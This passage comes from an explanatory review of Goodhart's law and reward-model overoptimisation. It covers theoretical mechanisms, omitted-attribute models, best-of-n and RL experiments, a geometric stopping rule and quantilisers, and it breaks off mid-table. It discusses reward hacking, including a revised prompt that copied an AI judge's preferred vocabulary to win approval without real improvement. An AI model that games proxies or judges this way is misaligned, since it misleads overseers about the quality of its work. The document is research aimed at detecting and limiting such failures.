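### Four mechanisms, and whether pressure drives them

Random error is only one reason a proxy can diverge from its target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, named regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. More pressure affects each differently.

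The hiring example shows the regressional mechanism, in which selecting for a high score also selects for luck. More pressure widens the gap, but with normal errors it never lowers the target. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, while *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* classes regressional and extremal effects as over-optimisation mistakes that people should be able to avoid. Both can be right, because the company can't stop luck from contributing to the winning score, but it can avoid taking that score at face value. If it knows the two variances, it can correct for luck, in this example by halving the score.

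Extremal effects occur when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the proxy working. One version comes from an oversimplified model. Suppose a crop gains *x* − 0.02*x*² units of yield from *x* units of fertiliser, and a farmer has only ever used up to 5. Over that range the squared term takes away at most half a unit, so "more fertiliser is better" fits the records well. But the yield peaks at 25 units of fertiliser, and by 50 the whole gain has disappeared. More pressure causes this failure by pushing the farmer far beyond the familiar range.

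In the other version, the relationship between proxy and target itself changes at some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the target equals the proxy plus one constant below the boundary and the proxy plus a different constant above it. If the second constant is lower, the target drops once, at the boundary, and then rises again with the proxy. The damage therefore depends on whether pressure pushes the proxy past the boundary, and enough further pressure could make up for the drop.

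Causal effects come from intervening in a system instead of selecting among cases that already exist. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. A single windmill has little effect, but enough of them in one area will slow the wind and make the original measurements useless. In their example of a teacher who alters pupils' marks, each altered mark widens the gap by the full amount of the change and has no direct effect on what the pupils know. Even one alteration makes that pupil's mark useless as evidence, so this failure can occur under low pressure.

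Adversarial effects involve a second source of pressure, another agent with different aims. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, a regulator selects for its own goal plus some irrelevant feature *X*. The other agent knows this and acts first, favouring cases in which both *X* and its own goal score highly. When the regulator later selects for high scores, it favours high *X* and so unknowingly serves the other agent's goal. Even weak selection by the agent can be enough, because most of the effect comes from the regulator's own pressure.

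The Hanoi bounty is an example of another adversarial type, in which the regulator's own incentive prompts the agents to act. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a similar story about snakes in colonial India. A larger bounty would have made rat farming more attractive, but the scheme failed only because farming was possible. Agents in these cases can use any of the other three mechanisms, so "adversarial" describes who causes the failure more than how it happens.

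These differences affect how we should test a proxy. Measuring the correlation and the tail may be enough for a random error, but no amount of data from ordinary conditions is enough for extremal and causal effects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide.

### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also fail because it leaves out something people value, even if it measures everything else without error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources and several attributes that people value. The AI system's proxy includes only some of those attributes.

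In the main example, a platform recommends content to users. The attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The target is the sum of all four. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100.

The starting values and the path below are invented, but the rule is theirs.

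| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the platform uses spare capacity and gives up a little diversity and wellbeing for much more revenue and quality. After the balanced stage, each further point of revenue reduces the omitted attributes by more than a point. By the end, the proxy has gained 10.1 points and the target has lost 1.9. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, every choice of two attributes for the proxy eventually lowered the target.

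The end of the table follows from a general theorem. If the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute a little further, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and get a higher score. Diversity falls to its minimum because it uses resources and adds nothing to the score.

This resembles the multitask model, in which a large bonus for basic skills led a teacher to stop teaching reasoning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is more general because it holds for any optimiser that eventually maximises the proxy.

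Driving the omitted attributes to their minimum may be worth the gains elsewhere if that minimum is tolerable. A second theorem uses a mathematical condition called compactness to identify when the loss can become arbitrarily large. The condition concerns the set of all states of the world that the available resources allow and that are at least as good as some chosen level. Compactness requires that moving far enough in any direction leads out of this set, to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

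Diminishing returns are a natural reason this condition would hold. The first hour of a user's attention may produce valuable engagement, while the tenth produces little and displaces something more important. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, given compactness, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the target below any chosen level, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

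One possible remedy is for the system to hold the omitted attributes constant. Then every gain in a suitable proxy is also a gain in the target. Another is for people to keep changing the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Each version of the proxy works only near the current state, so people must replace it before the system moves too far. This remedy also assumes that the system never wastes resources. If the system might sacrifice a large amount of wellbeing for a tiny gain in revenue, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once.

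### Neth's criticism

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) points out two weaknesses of compactness. Compactness doesn't guarantee that the target falls in a particular case, and it excludes many cases in which the target does fall.

Neth uses a world with two features, such as happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). The target is their sum, and neither can fall below zero. Limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. The proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, so the target also ends at about 4.25, wherever the process began.

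| Starting point (*x*, *y*) | Target at the start | Target after maximising *x* | Best possible target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 |

Compactness holds in both rows, but the target falls only in the second. In the first, the floor under beauty prevents the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees a loss only if the floor is low enough, and in reality the floor may be too high.

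Compactness also rules out any target with a limit to how bad things can get. We could replace *x* + *y* with a score between 0 and 1 that ranks every state in the same order. Maximising happiness would still leave the person who started at (3, 3) worse off, but compactness would no longer hold. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on the numbers we assign to states, not only on how we rank them.

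Neth proposes two alternatives. One, Minimal Balance, requires that every possible state with the highest target value has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. When this holds, maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome, because it drives all the omitted features to their minimum. Both starting points satisfy it, since *x* and *y* are both 3.32 in the best state.

Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. When this holds, proxy optimisation must eventually leave us worse off than if we had done nothing. The condition holds at the starting point (3, 3), where optimisation is harmful, but not at (2, 2), where it is beneficial.

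Neth defines two measures of loss, which match the two conditions. Ideal proxy loss is the best possible target value minus the value that proxy optimisation reaches, which is about 2.4 in both rows. Actual proxy loss is the present target value minus that same final value, which is −0.25 for the first row and 1.75 for the second. Finding and maximising the true target is worthwhile if it would sacrifice less value than the ideal proxy loss. Whether a proxy is harmful depends on which loss is meant, because optimising it can improve on the present and still fall well short of what was possible, as in the first row.

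Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the recommendation example, a platform with no diversity but a good mix of the other attributes could reach a target value of 17.3, better than the starting 16. The same is true of a platform with no wellbeing, so Actual Balance fails. Optimising the proxy still lowers the target to 14.1, because it removes both attributes at once. A weaker condition, that every state with all the omitted features at their minimum is worse than the starting state, would also cover this case.

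The condition is also close to the conclusion it supports. Once we know that the omitted features will fall to their minimum, assuming that this would be worse than the present leaves little to prove. The condition is useful in practice because people can judge whether it holds without measuring the target precisely. For example, a university department that rewards publication counts can ask whether any number of papers would make up for having no original ones.

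All of these results describe where the process ends, not how quickly it gets there. Neth acknowledges that predicting the short run would require stronger assumptions about how the optimiser moves. So a proxy that would eventually do harm may help for as long as people use it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches a similar conclusion about capability by considering how much information the proxy contains about what people want. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits of this information. But for any number of bits, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent produces a better outcome than the status quo. This result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, establishes that a beneficial level of capability exists but doesn't identify that level for any real system.

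### How the assumptions compare

Each row below gives the effect of increasing pressure under one assumption, with everything else as in the model it comes from.

| Assumption | Effect on the gap | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal target and error | Grows without limit | Rises without limit, but more and more slowly |
| Target with a limited range, exponential error | Grows without limit | Rises, then levels off |
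| Target with a limited range, power-law error | Grows without limit | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |
| Target with a much heavier tail than the error | Settles near the average error | Rises without limit |
| Heavy-tailed errors that are largest where the target is worst | Grows without limit | Can fall to its minimum, or without limit if it has none |
| Heavy-tailed error, with KL divergence kept small | Can grow without limit | May gain almost nothing |
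| Relationship changes beyond a boundary | Can jump at the boundary | Can drop at the boundary, then rise again |
| Someone alters the measure directly | Grows by the full rise in the proxy | No direct effect |
| Proxy omits attributes that share resources | Grows as resources move to the proxy | May rise at first; can end above or below its starting level |
| The same, with Actual Balance | Grows as resources move to the proxy | Ends below its starting level |

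## What has been measured as pressure on AI systems' proxies increases?

To find out which theoretical curve a real system follows, researchers have to measure the target separately from the proxy as they increase the pressure. Using human judges for this is expensive, because each point on the curve is an average over many questions and the differences can be small. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model instead of human judges.

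### A reward model in place of human judges

The stand-in, which Gao and colleagues call the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters. It scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer was always marked as preferred. The researchers generated 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models on the rest. These smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were the proxies, and the gold score was the target.

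They then used each proxy to improve a language model's answers to a wide range of instructions, either by best-of-*n* selection with up to 60,000 candidates or by reinforcement learning. Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well, with *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

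best-of-*n*: gain in gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α and β differ between methods and between reward models. In the best-of-*n* formula, α is the initial rate at which the gold score rises, and β determines how strongly the curve bends downwards. The slope is α − 2β*d*, so the curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, *d* = α/β, the gain is back to zero.

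For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, or 4 nats of KL divergence, which takes about 147 candidates to reach.

| Candidates (*n*) | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first ten candidates bring most of the benefit. After the peak, losing a third of that benefit takes about 400 times as many candidates, because *d* grows slowly with *n*.

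The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1 and returns to zero when *d* is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, so it falls more gradually relative to where it peaks. Its formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it probably doesn't hold near that point.

They found both formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rose roughly in proportion to *d*.

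### What moved the peak

Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. As their size increased, β fell smoothly under both methods, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, while using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

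The size of the language model that gave the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Only two sizes were compared, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can do so.

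At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-*n*, but it later reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score.

Independent normal errors never lower the target, so Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

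The main limit of the experiment is that the gold scores come from a model rather than from human judges. For the test question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top choice among ten candidates was "A sponge", which received a gold score of 0.48. Among 30,000 candidates, its top choice was an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles, which received 0.55. Most people would surely prefer the sponge. The curves average over many questions, so one odd score has little effect, but any mistake that the gold model makes consistently is counted as quality. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels. Real reward models may differ from human judges in ways that these proxies did not differ from the gold model.

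### Training without a separate reward model

Developers can train a language model directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimisation (DPO). With no separate model scoring the answers, it might seem to leave nothing to over-optimise.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the penalty weakened and the models moved further from their starting points, the share of comparisons they won rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, a model often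 did best a quarter of the way through its first pass over the data, then got worse with further training.

These methods still use a proxy reward, which is higher the more likely the model has become to give an answer since training began. The training data constrain only the difference in this reward between the two answers in each pair. Very different models can therefore fit the same pairs equally well, and some of them write worse summaries.

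The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest did so much less, and hardly at all under IPO. Gao and colleagues had found that language model size made little difference. The two results are compatible because, in direct training, one network acts as both the language model and the reward model, so enlarging it probably improves the proxy too.

Gao's reinforcement learning formula also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in *d*, the same shape as the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about as well. The data support a rise followed by a fall, but they aren't enough to tell which of the two formulas describes it better.

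### When the answers can be checked

Answers to maths problems and programming tasks can be marked right or wrong, so the target doesn't depend on a judge's taste. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) applied best-of-*n* to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using several language models and a reward model called OASST. As *n* grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

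A low average error does not prevent this. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of answers exactly right but gives a perfect score of 1 to the other 1%, which are worth 0. Its mean squared error is 0.01. The chance that at least one candidate is such an answer is about 10% with ten candidates and more than 99% with 500.

Huang and colleagues prove that the attainable quality depends on this error and on how often the starting model produces good answers. For any selection method, there is a case in which the result falls short of a good alternative by at least

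¼ × √(*C* × mean squared error)

where *C* measures how much more often the alternative gives its answers than the starting model does. If the good answers make up 1% of what the starting model writes, an alternative that gives only those has a *C* of 100. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is then at least a quarter of a point. This is a worst case, so a real reward model with the same average error may do much better.

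They also prove that best-of-*n* can achieve the best possible result only under strict conditions and with a well-chosen *n*, and that its performance can decline once *n* passes a threshold. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about the method when the target is the win rate, but also finds that too large an *n* can lower performance.

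### Where in the ranking the errors lie

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give an exact account of when best-of-*n* declines. If *Q*(*u*) is the average true quality of answers at rank *u* by proxy score, with ranks again running from 0 to 1, the expected quality of the winner is

the integral of *Q*(*u*) × *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ from *u* = 0 to 1

As *n* grows, the winner is more likely to come from the very top of the ranking. The winner's quality can fall only if *Q* falls somewhere along the ranking, and a fall near the top starts to affect it when *n* is large enough that the winner is likely to come from there.

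Suppose 50% of the answers in the bottom 90% of the ranking are correct, and 80% of those in the top 10% are, except in a small band at the very top where only 30% are correct.

| Candidates (*n*) | Correct, if the bad band is the top 1% | Correct, if it is the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 4 | 58% | 60% |
| 16 | 67% | 74% |
| 64 | 56% | 77% |
| 256 | 34% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 48% |

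A researcher who stopped at 16 candidates would find that selection helps in both cases. At 64, the two curves have already parted.

The same reasoning limits how often the curve can change direction. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a limit of one turning point. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that the curve never changes direction more often than *Q* does.

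They then tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable results, including maths, science questions and programming. Each prompt had 32 candidate answers. Of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, only one showed a clear rise and then a fall in success rate. This was Eurus-RM-7B on the programming task, where the success rate peaked with two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32.

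Three other reward models, also tested on programming, lowered the success rate with even the smallest amount of selection. With 32 candidates, the rate was 17.1 points lower for InternLM2-7B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B. Because the target never rose, these cases don't count as over-optimisation as defined here, though they are arguably worse.

In a separate test, a current language model wrote 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a harder set, and four reward models ranked the answers. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, accuracy did not clearly fall for any of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set. When Tulu, one of the reward models, received only the answers to MATH-500, accuracy peaked at four candidates and then fell by 6 points.

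The fall largely disappeared when the researchers replaced the question with a placeholder, which suggests that missing information was not the main cause. The answer-only version had also changed the format of the conversation, and this probably contributed. A seemingly minor change in how a reward model receives its input can therefore move the peak a long way.

### Recent tests with current models and human ratings

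Gui's results differ from Huang's, although both used best-of-*n* on the same GSM8K problems. The two teams used different language models and reward models, and Gui's team counted a fall only if it passed a strict statistical test. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) also found that its target, the average score of two gold reward models, did not rise and then fall with up to 256 candidates.

The project then turned to reinforcement learning, where a pilot run again showed no clear over-optimisation. The researchers reran one pilot with a check every ten steps, because the model had originally moved more than 4 nats before the first check. In Gao's curves, the original, wider spacing could miss much of the initial rise, and perhaps the peak.

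Aouad and colleagues came closest to repeating Gao's design with current models. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they tried up to 8,192 candidates. They wanted to know how the highest gold score in that range depends on *M*, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for this. The new results fitted

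highest gain = *a* + *b* × √(log *M*)

for values of *M* from 600 to 300,000. Under this rule, five times as much data raises the peak by a similar amount wherever one starts, though slightly less each time. The pattern survived when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log *M* without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact rule is less certain than the diminishing returns.

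The theory explains why the gain is limited, but not why the target would fall. A given number of comparisons contains only so much information about quality, so letting the model change further eventually stops helping. Whether the target then falls depends on what the proxy rewards once that information is used up.

None of the tests so far used people as the judges. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. They gradually gave more weight to texts with high proxy scores and measured how the average human rating changed. For small movements, they prove that

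gain in human rating ≈ *A* × √KL + *B* × KL

This is Gao's best-of-*n* formula with *A* in place of α and *B* in place of −β, but here it is derived mathematically instead of found by trying different curves. *A* is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human rating, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 point, *A* is 0.71, so a movement of 0.1 nats should raise the average rating by about 0.22 points before the correction from *B*.

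Choi and colleagues estimated *A* and *B* from 30% of the texts and predicted the gains on the rest. Including *B* made the predictions more accurate than using *A* alone, so the curve's bend is measurable in human ratings. However, they tested only movements of up to 0.1 nats, and even best-of-two selection moves a model about 0.19 nats by the usual formula. The result therefore supports the beginning of Gao's curve but can't show whether human ratings eventually fall. When the researchers trained a real model with DPO, the gain, as scored by a reward model, was about half of what ideal reweighting would have given at the same KL.

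### Training, choosing among outputs and rewriting prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares training, selection and prompt revision mainly through mathematics, without new experiments with language models.

One formal result is that, if the proxy and target both run from 0 to 1, moving a model by a given KL divergence changes the gap between them by at most 2 × √(KL/2). A movement of 0.02 nats can change the gap by at most 0.2. For best-of-two, the limit is 0.62, so the guarantee is useful only for very small movements. It applies to all three methods, but only if someone measures the change in behaviour.

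If training can produce every behaviour that a set of prompts can produce, then the largest possible gap under training is at least as large as the largest under those prompts. Training won't necessarily reach that gap, or reach it sooner.

Distance alone doesn't determine which method is riskier. Suppose a model has three equally likely answers, all worthless, and the proxy scores one of them 1 and the others 0. The gap between the average proxy score and the true value starts at 0.33. A change of 0.28 nats that makes the overrated answer less likely lowers the gap to 0.15, while a change of only 0.013 nats that makes it more likely raises the gap to 0.40.

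The paper's larger example has five possible answers. The most common one, with a probability of 50%, is worthless, and the best one, with a probability of 16%, is worth 0.9. One proxy overrates two rare answers, and another overrates the most common one. The example models training as free reweighting of the answers and prompting as a limited shift in one fixed direction. The average true score starts at 0.31.

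| Method | Rare answers overrated: highest true score | Rare answers overrated: final true score | Common answer overrated: final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-*n*, up to 4,096 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Stand-in for prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

When the proxy overrates rare answers, all three methods improve the true score at first. Best-of-*n* peaks at eight candidates, and at 100 it scores below its starting point. When the proxy overrates the common answer, every method ends far below its starting point. The limited shift therefore protects against an error on rare answers but not against one on the common answer. The final scores can't be used to rank the methods, because they depend on how far the example pushes each one. Under stronger pressure, the stand-in for training would also fall to 0.10.

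Training and selection also use the proxy differently, because training depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-*n*, but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

Gao and colleagues measured whole curves for training and selection with the same proxies, but there is no comparable curve for prompts. The main figures for prompts come from an earlier paper by the same author about a system in commercial use. One revised prompt copied the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred, and the share of explanations the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. The gap between proxy and target clearly widened, but two measurements can't show whether further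 revisions would have made the target fall.

### A simulated app that holds attention

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) uses a simple simulation to study engagement as a proxy for human flourishing. Apps often optimise engagement, the time people spend on them, because it is easier to measure. In the simulation, a person moves around a grid and tries to satisfy five needs in order, from shelter up to self-actualisation. Each useful square has a salience, which determines how strongly it attracts the person, and a rate at which it satisfies a need. The person stays on a square until that need is met or a more basic one becomes urgent.

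In the supportive version, the squares that attract the person most also satisfy needs fastest, so making them easier to find should raise both engagement and flourishing. The adversarial version adds squares that are more attractive but satisfy the need for belonging more slowly, like a social media feed that appeals to a lonely person without providing friendship.

Suppose a person needs 10 units of belonging. They stay for five steps on a good square that provides 2 units per step, but for 20 steps on an engineered one that provides half a unit. Engagement quadruples, but the person has less time for the higher needs, and their other needs run down meanwhile. So if an app first became easier to find and then less satisfying, engagement would rise throughout, while flourishing would rise and then fall.

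Lehman chose the rules so that engagement and flourishing could diverge. The simulation therefore illustrates a mechanism and is not evidence about how often real apps cause harm. It differs from Gao's experiment because engagement is measured without error. The harm comes from what engagement leaves out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a recommendation platform.

### Why the curves have different shapes

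| Work | How pressure increased | Measure of the target | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Best-of-*n* up to 60,000; reinforcement learning | Gold reward model | Rise, then fall |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Direct training with weaker penalties | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | Rise, then fall; almost no fall for the largest model under IPO |
| Huang and colleagues | Best-of-*n* | Correct maths answers | Rise, then fall |
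| Gui and colleagues | Best-of-*n* up to 32 | Correct answers on five tasks | One rise and fall and three falls from the start in 65 combinations |
| *Rent-Seeking Language Models* | Best-of-*n* up to 256 | Two gold reward models | No rise and fall |
| Choi and colleagues | Reweighting up to 0.1 nats | Human ratings | Only the start of the curve |

Some of the differences come from how much optimisation pressure each study applied. Best-of-32 moves a model by at most 2.5 nats and best-of-256 by at most 4.6, while Gao's longest runs of best-of-*n* reached 10. Studies that stopped early may have missed a later fall. But the amount of pressure can't explain all the differences, since Eurus-RM-7B was already past its peak at four candidates.

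Another likely reason is that reward models have improved. Gao's proxies were small by current standards, and his results imply that larger ones should peak later. Yet Nemotron-340B, over 100 times the size of Gao's largest proxy, still made programming results worse. A larger proxy helps only if it removes the errors that selection finds, and Nemotron-340B still ranked too many incorrect programs at the top.

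Where those errors occur also explains why some curves fall immediately. A little pressure is enough to do harm if the proxy overrates answers that the model already gives often, but the target can improve for a long time first if only rare answers are overrated. The tail of the error distribution also matters because it affects how many of the highest-scoring answers rank there because of error.

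Finally, the choice of target can hide a decline in quality. A gold reward model may share a flaw with the proxy, such as favouring long answers, and its score will then keep rising as the answers get longer and worse. Tests that check whether a program works give no credit for length. A curve with no downturn is therefore better evidence that quality has held up when the target is a checked answer than when it is another model's score.

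## Can the right amount of pressure be found and kept to?

An intermediate amount of pressure is best when early gains in the proxy also improve the target and later ones do not. In the example of research proposals with power-law errors, average quality was highest when the funder kept about 8% of them, and in Gao's experiments the gold score peaked partway through optimisation. The peak is easy to see on a plot of the target against pressure. It is much harder to find without measuring the target, and people usually adopt a proxy because the target is hard to measure.

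The proxy score rises both before and after the true score peaks, so it can't be used to locate the peak. Any method for choosing a limit therefore needs other information, such as how far the proxy can be from the target, how much harm ordinary behaviour does, or the true scores of a sample.

### A path that turns at a boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the peak geometrically. It describes each policy, an agent's rule for choosing actions, by how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. With these frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point, and all possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's total reward is the sum of its frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation, so each reward function has one direction in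 which total reward rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree.

Suppose the policies form a region on a map and the proxy is the number of kilometres north of the start. A walker goes 10 km due north and meets a fence. The fence runs mostly west but slightly north, so following it until they are 10 km further west also takes them another 2 km north. The true reward might be 0.8 points per kilometre north plus 0.6 per kilometre east, or the 0.6 might be per kilometre west instead. In either case, the direction in which the true reward rises fastest is about 37 degrees from the proxy's.

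| Position | Proxy | True reward if east is good | True reward if west is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the fence | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| End of the walk | 12 | 3.6 | 15.6 |

The map, the route and the proxy scores are the same in both cases, so the walker can't tell from them whether to stop at the fence.

Training that always moves in the direction of steepest proxy gain behaves like the walker. Inside the solid, it improves the true reward as long as the directions of steepest gain for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart. When it reaches a face it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In a space with many dimensions, it meets one face after another. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. The path therefore turns further away from the direction of steepest proxy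 gain, which makes a later fall in the true reward more likely.

### How often did the true reward fall?

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees and random environments with up to 512 states. In each, they drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make ten proxies, ranging from very similar to the true reward to almost unrelated to it. They varied pressure by changing how strongly the agent favours high-reward actions over random ones. This setting is like the strength of a KL penalty and doesn't measure effort.

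The true reward fell below its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger falls and earlier peaks. The number of states made no clear difference, which suggests the problem persists in larger environments, though 512 states is still tiny.

The 19.3% figure counts even very small falls and depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards. Developers don't choose proxies at random, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often real training goes wrong. It does show that a fall can occur without a deliberate exploit or a learned reward model, though most proxies in this setting did not cause one.

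### A stopping rule and its price

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose we know that the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues prove that some true reward within that angle would fall on the next step exactly when

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction

In the walking example, the length is 1. The first leg gains 1 km north for every kilometre walked, and the second gains about 0.2 km. With θ at 37 degrees, sin θ is 0.6, so under the rule the walker should stop at the fence. If θ were 5 degrees, sin θ would be 0.09 and the walker could safely continue.

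Because the gain per unit of distance never increases, no later step would be safe for every possible true reward either, so the stopping point has the best worst case of any point on the path. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, but the formal statement is correct. Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective for finding the policy with the best worst case among all policies. In this example, that means maximising 0.8 × km north − 0.6 × km sideways.

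The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random environments to 44% in a grid where the agent could slip off a cliff. In the random environments the typical loss was close to zero, and a minority of bad cases raised the average. The walker example illustrates how such losses arise: stopping at the fence avoids a drop from 8 to 3.6 if east is good, but gives up 7.6 of a possible 15.6 if west is good.

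The researchers had created the true rewards, so they could calculate the angle. A developer would have to estimate it, for example by asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour. If the estimate is too low, the rule may offer no protection, and if it is too high, training stops earlier than necessary. The rule therefore doesn't require the full target, but it does require reliable information about it.

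### Choosing at random from the best few

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an AI system that has to make money on the stock market and does not take into account whether it causes a crash. The paper it announces, by Jessica Taylor, proposes the quantiliser as a safer alternative to a system that always picks the highest-scoring option.

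A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as those that competent human traders would make. It ranks the plans by proxy score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks a plan from that fraction at random, in proportion to its original probability. A plan *a* with original probability *p*(*a*) now has probability *p*(*a*) ÷ *q* if it is in the top fraction and zero otherwise.

Now suppose each plan has a hidden cost *c*(*a*), which is never negative. Then

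expected cost = sum over the top plans of [*p*(*a*) ÷ *q*] × *c*(*a*)

≤ (1 ÷ *q*) × sum over all plans of *p*(*a*) × *c*(*a*)

The second line holds because including the other plans can't lower the total cost. The sum in that line is the average cost under the trusted distribution, so the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that average. If human traders' plans have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash and *q* is 1%, the quantiliser's chance of causing one is at most 1 in 10,000. A maximiser has no such limit, because it always picks the highest-scoring plan, even if that plan causes a crash.

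This bound can also help choose *q*. Suppose the proxy scores of the trusted plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a plan's true value is its score minus a hidden cost that averages 0.0002.

| Share kept (*q*) | Average proxy score | Highest possible average cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
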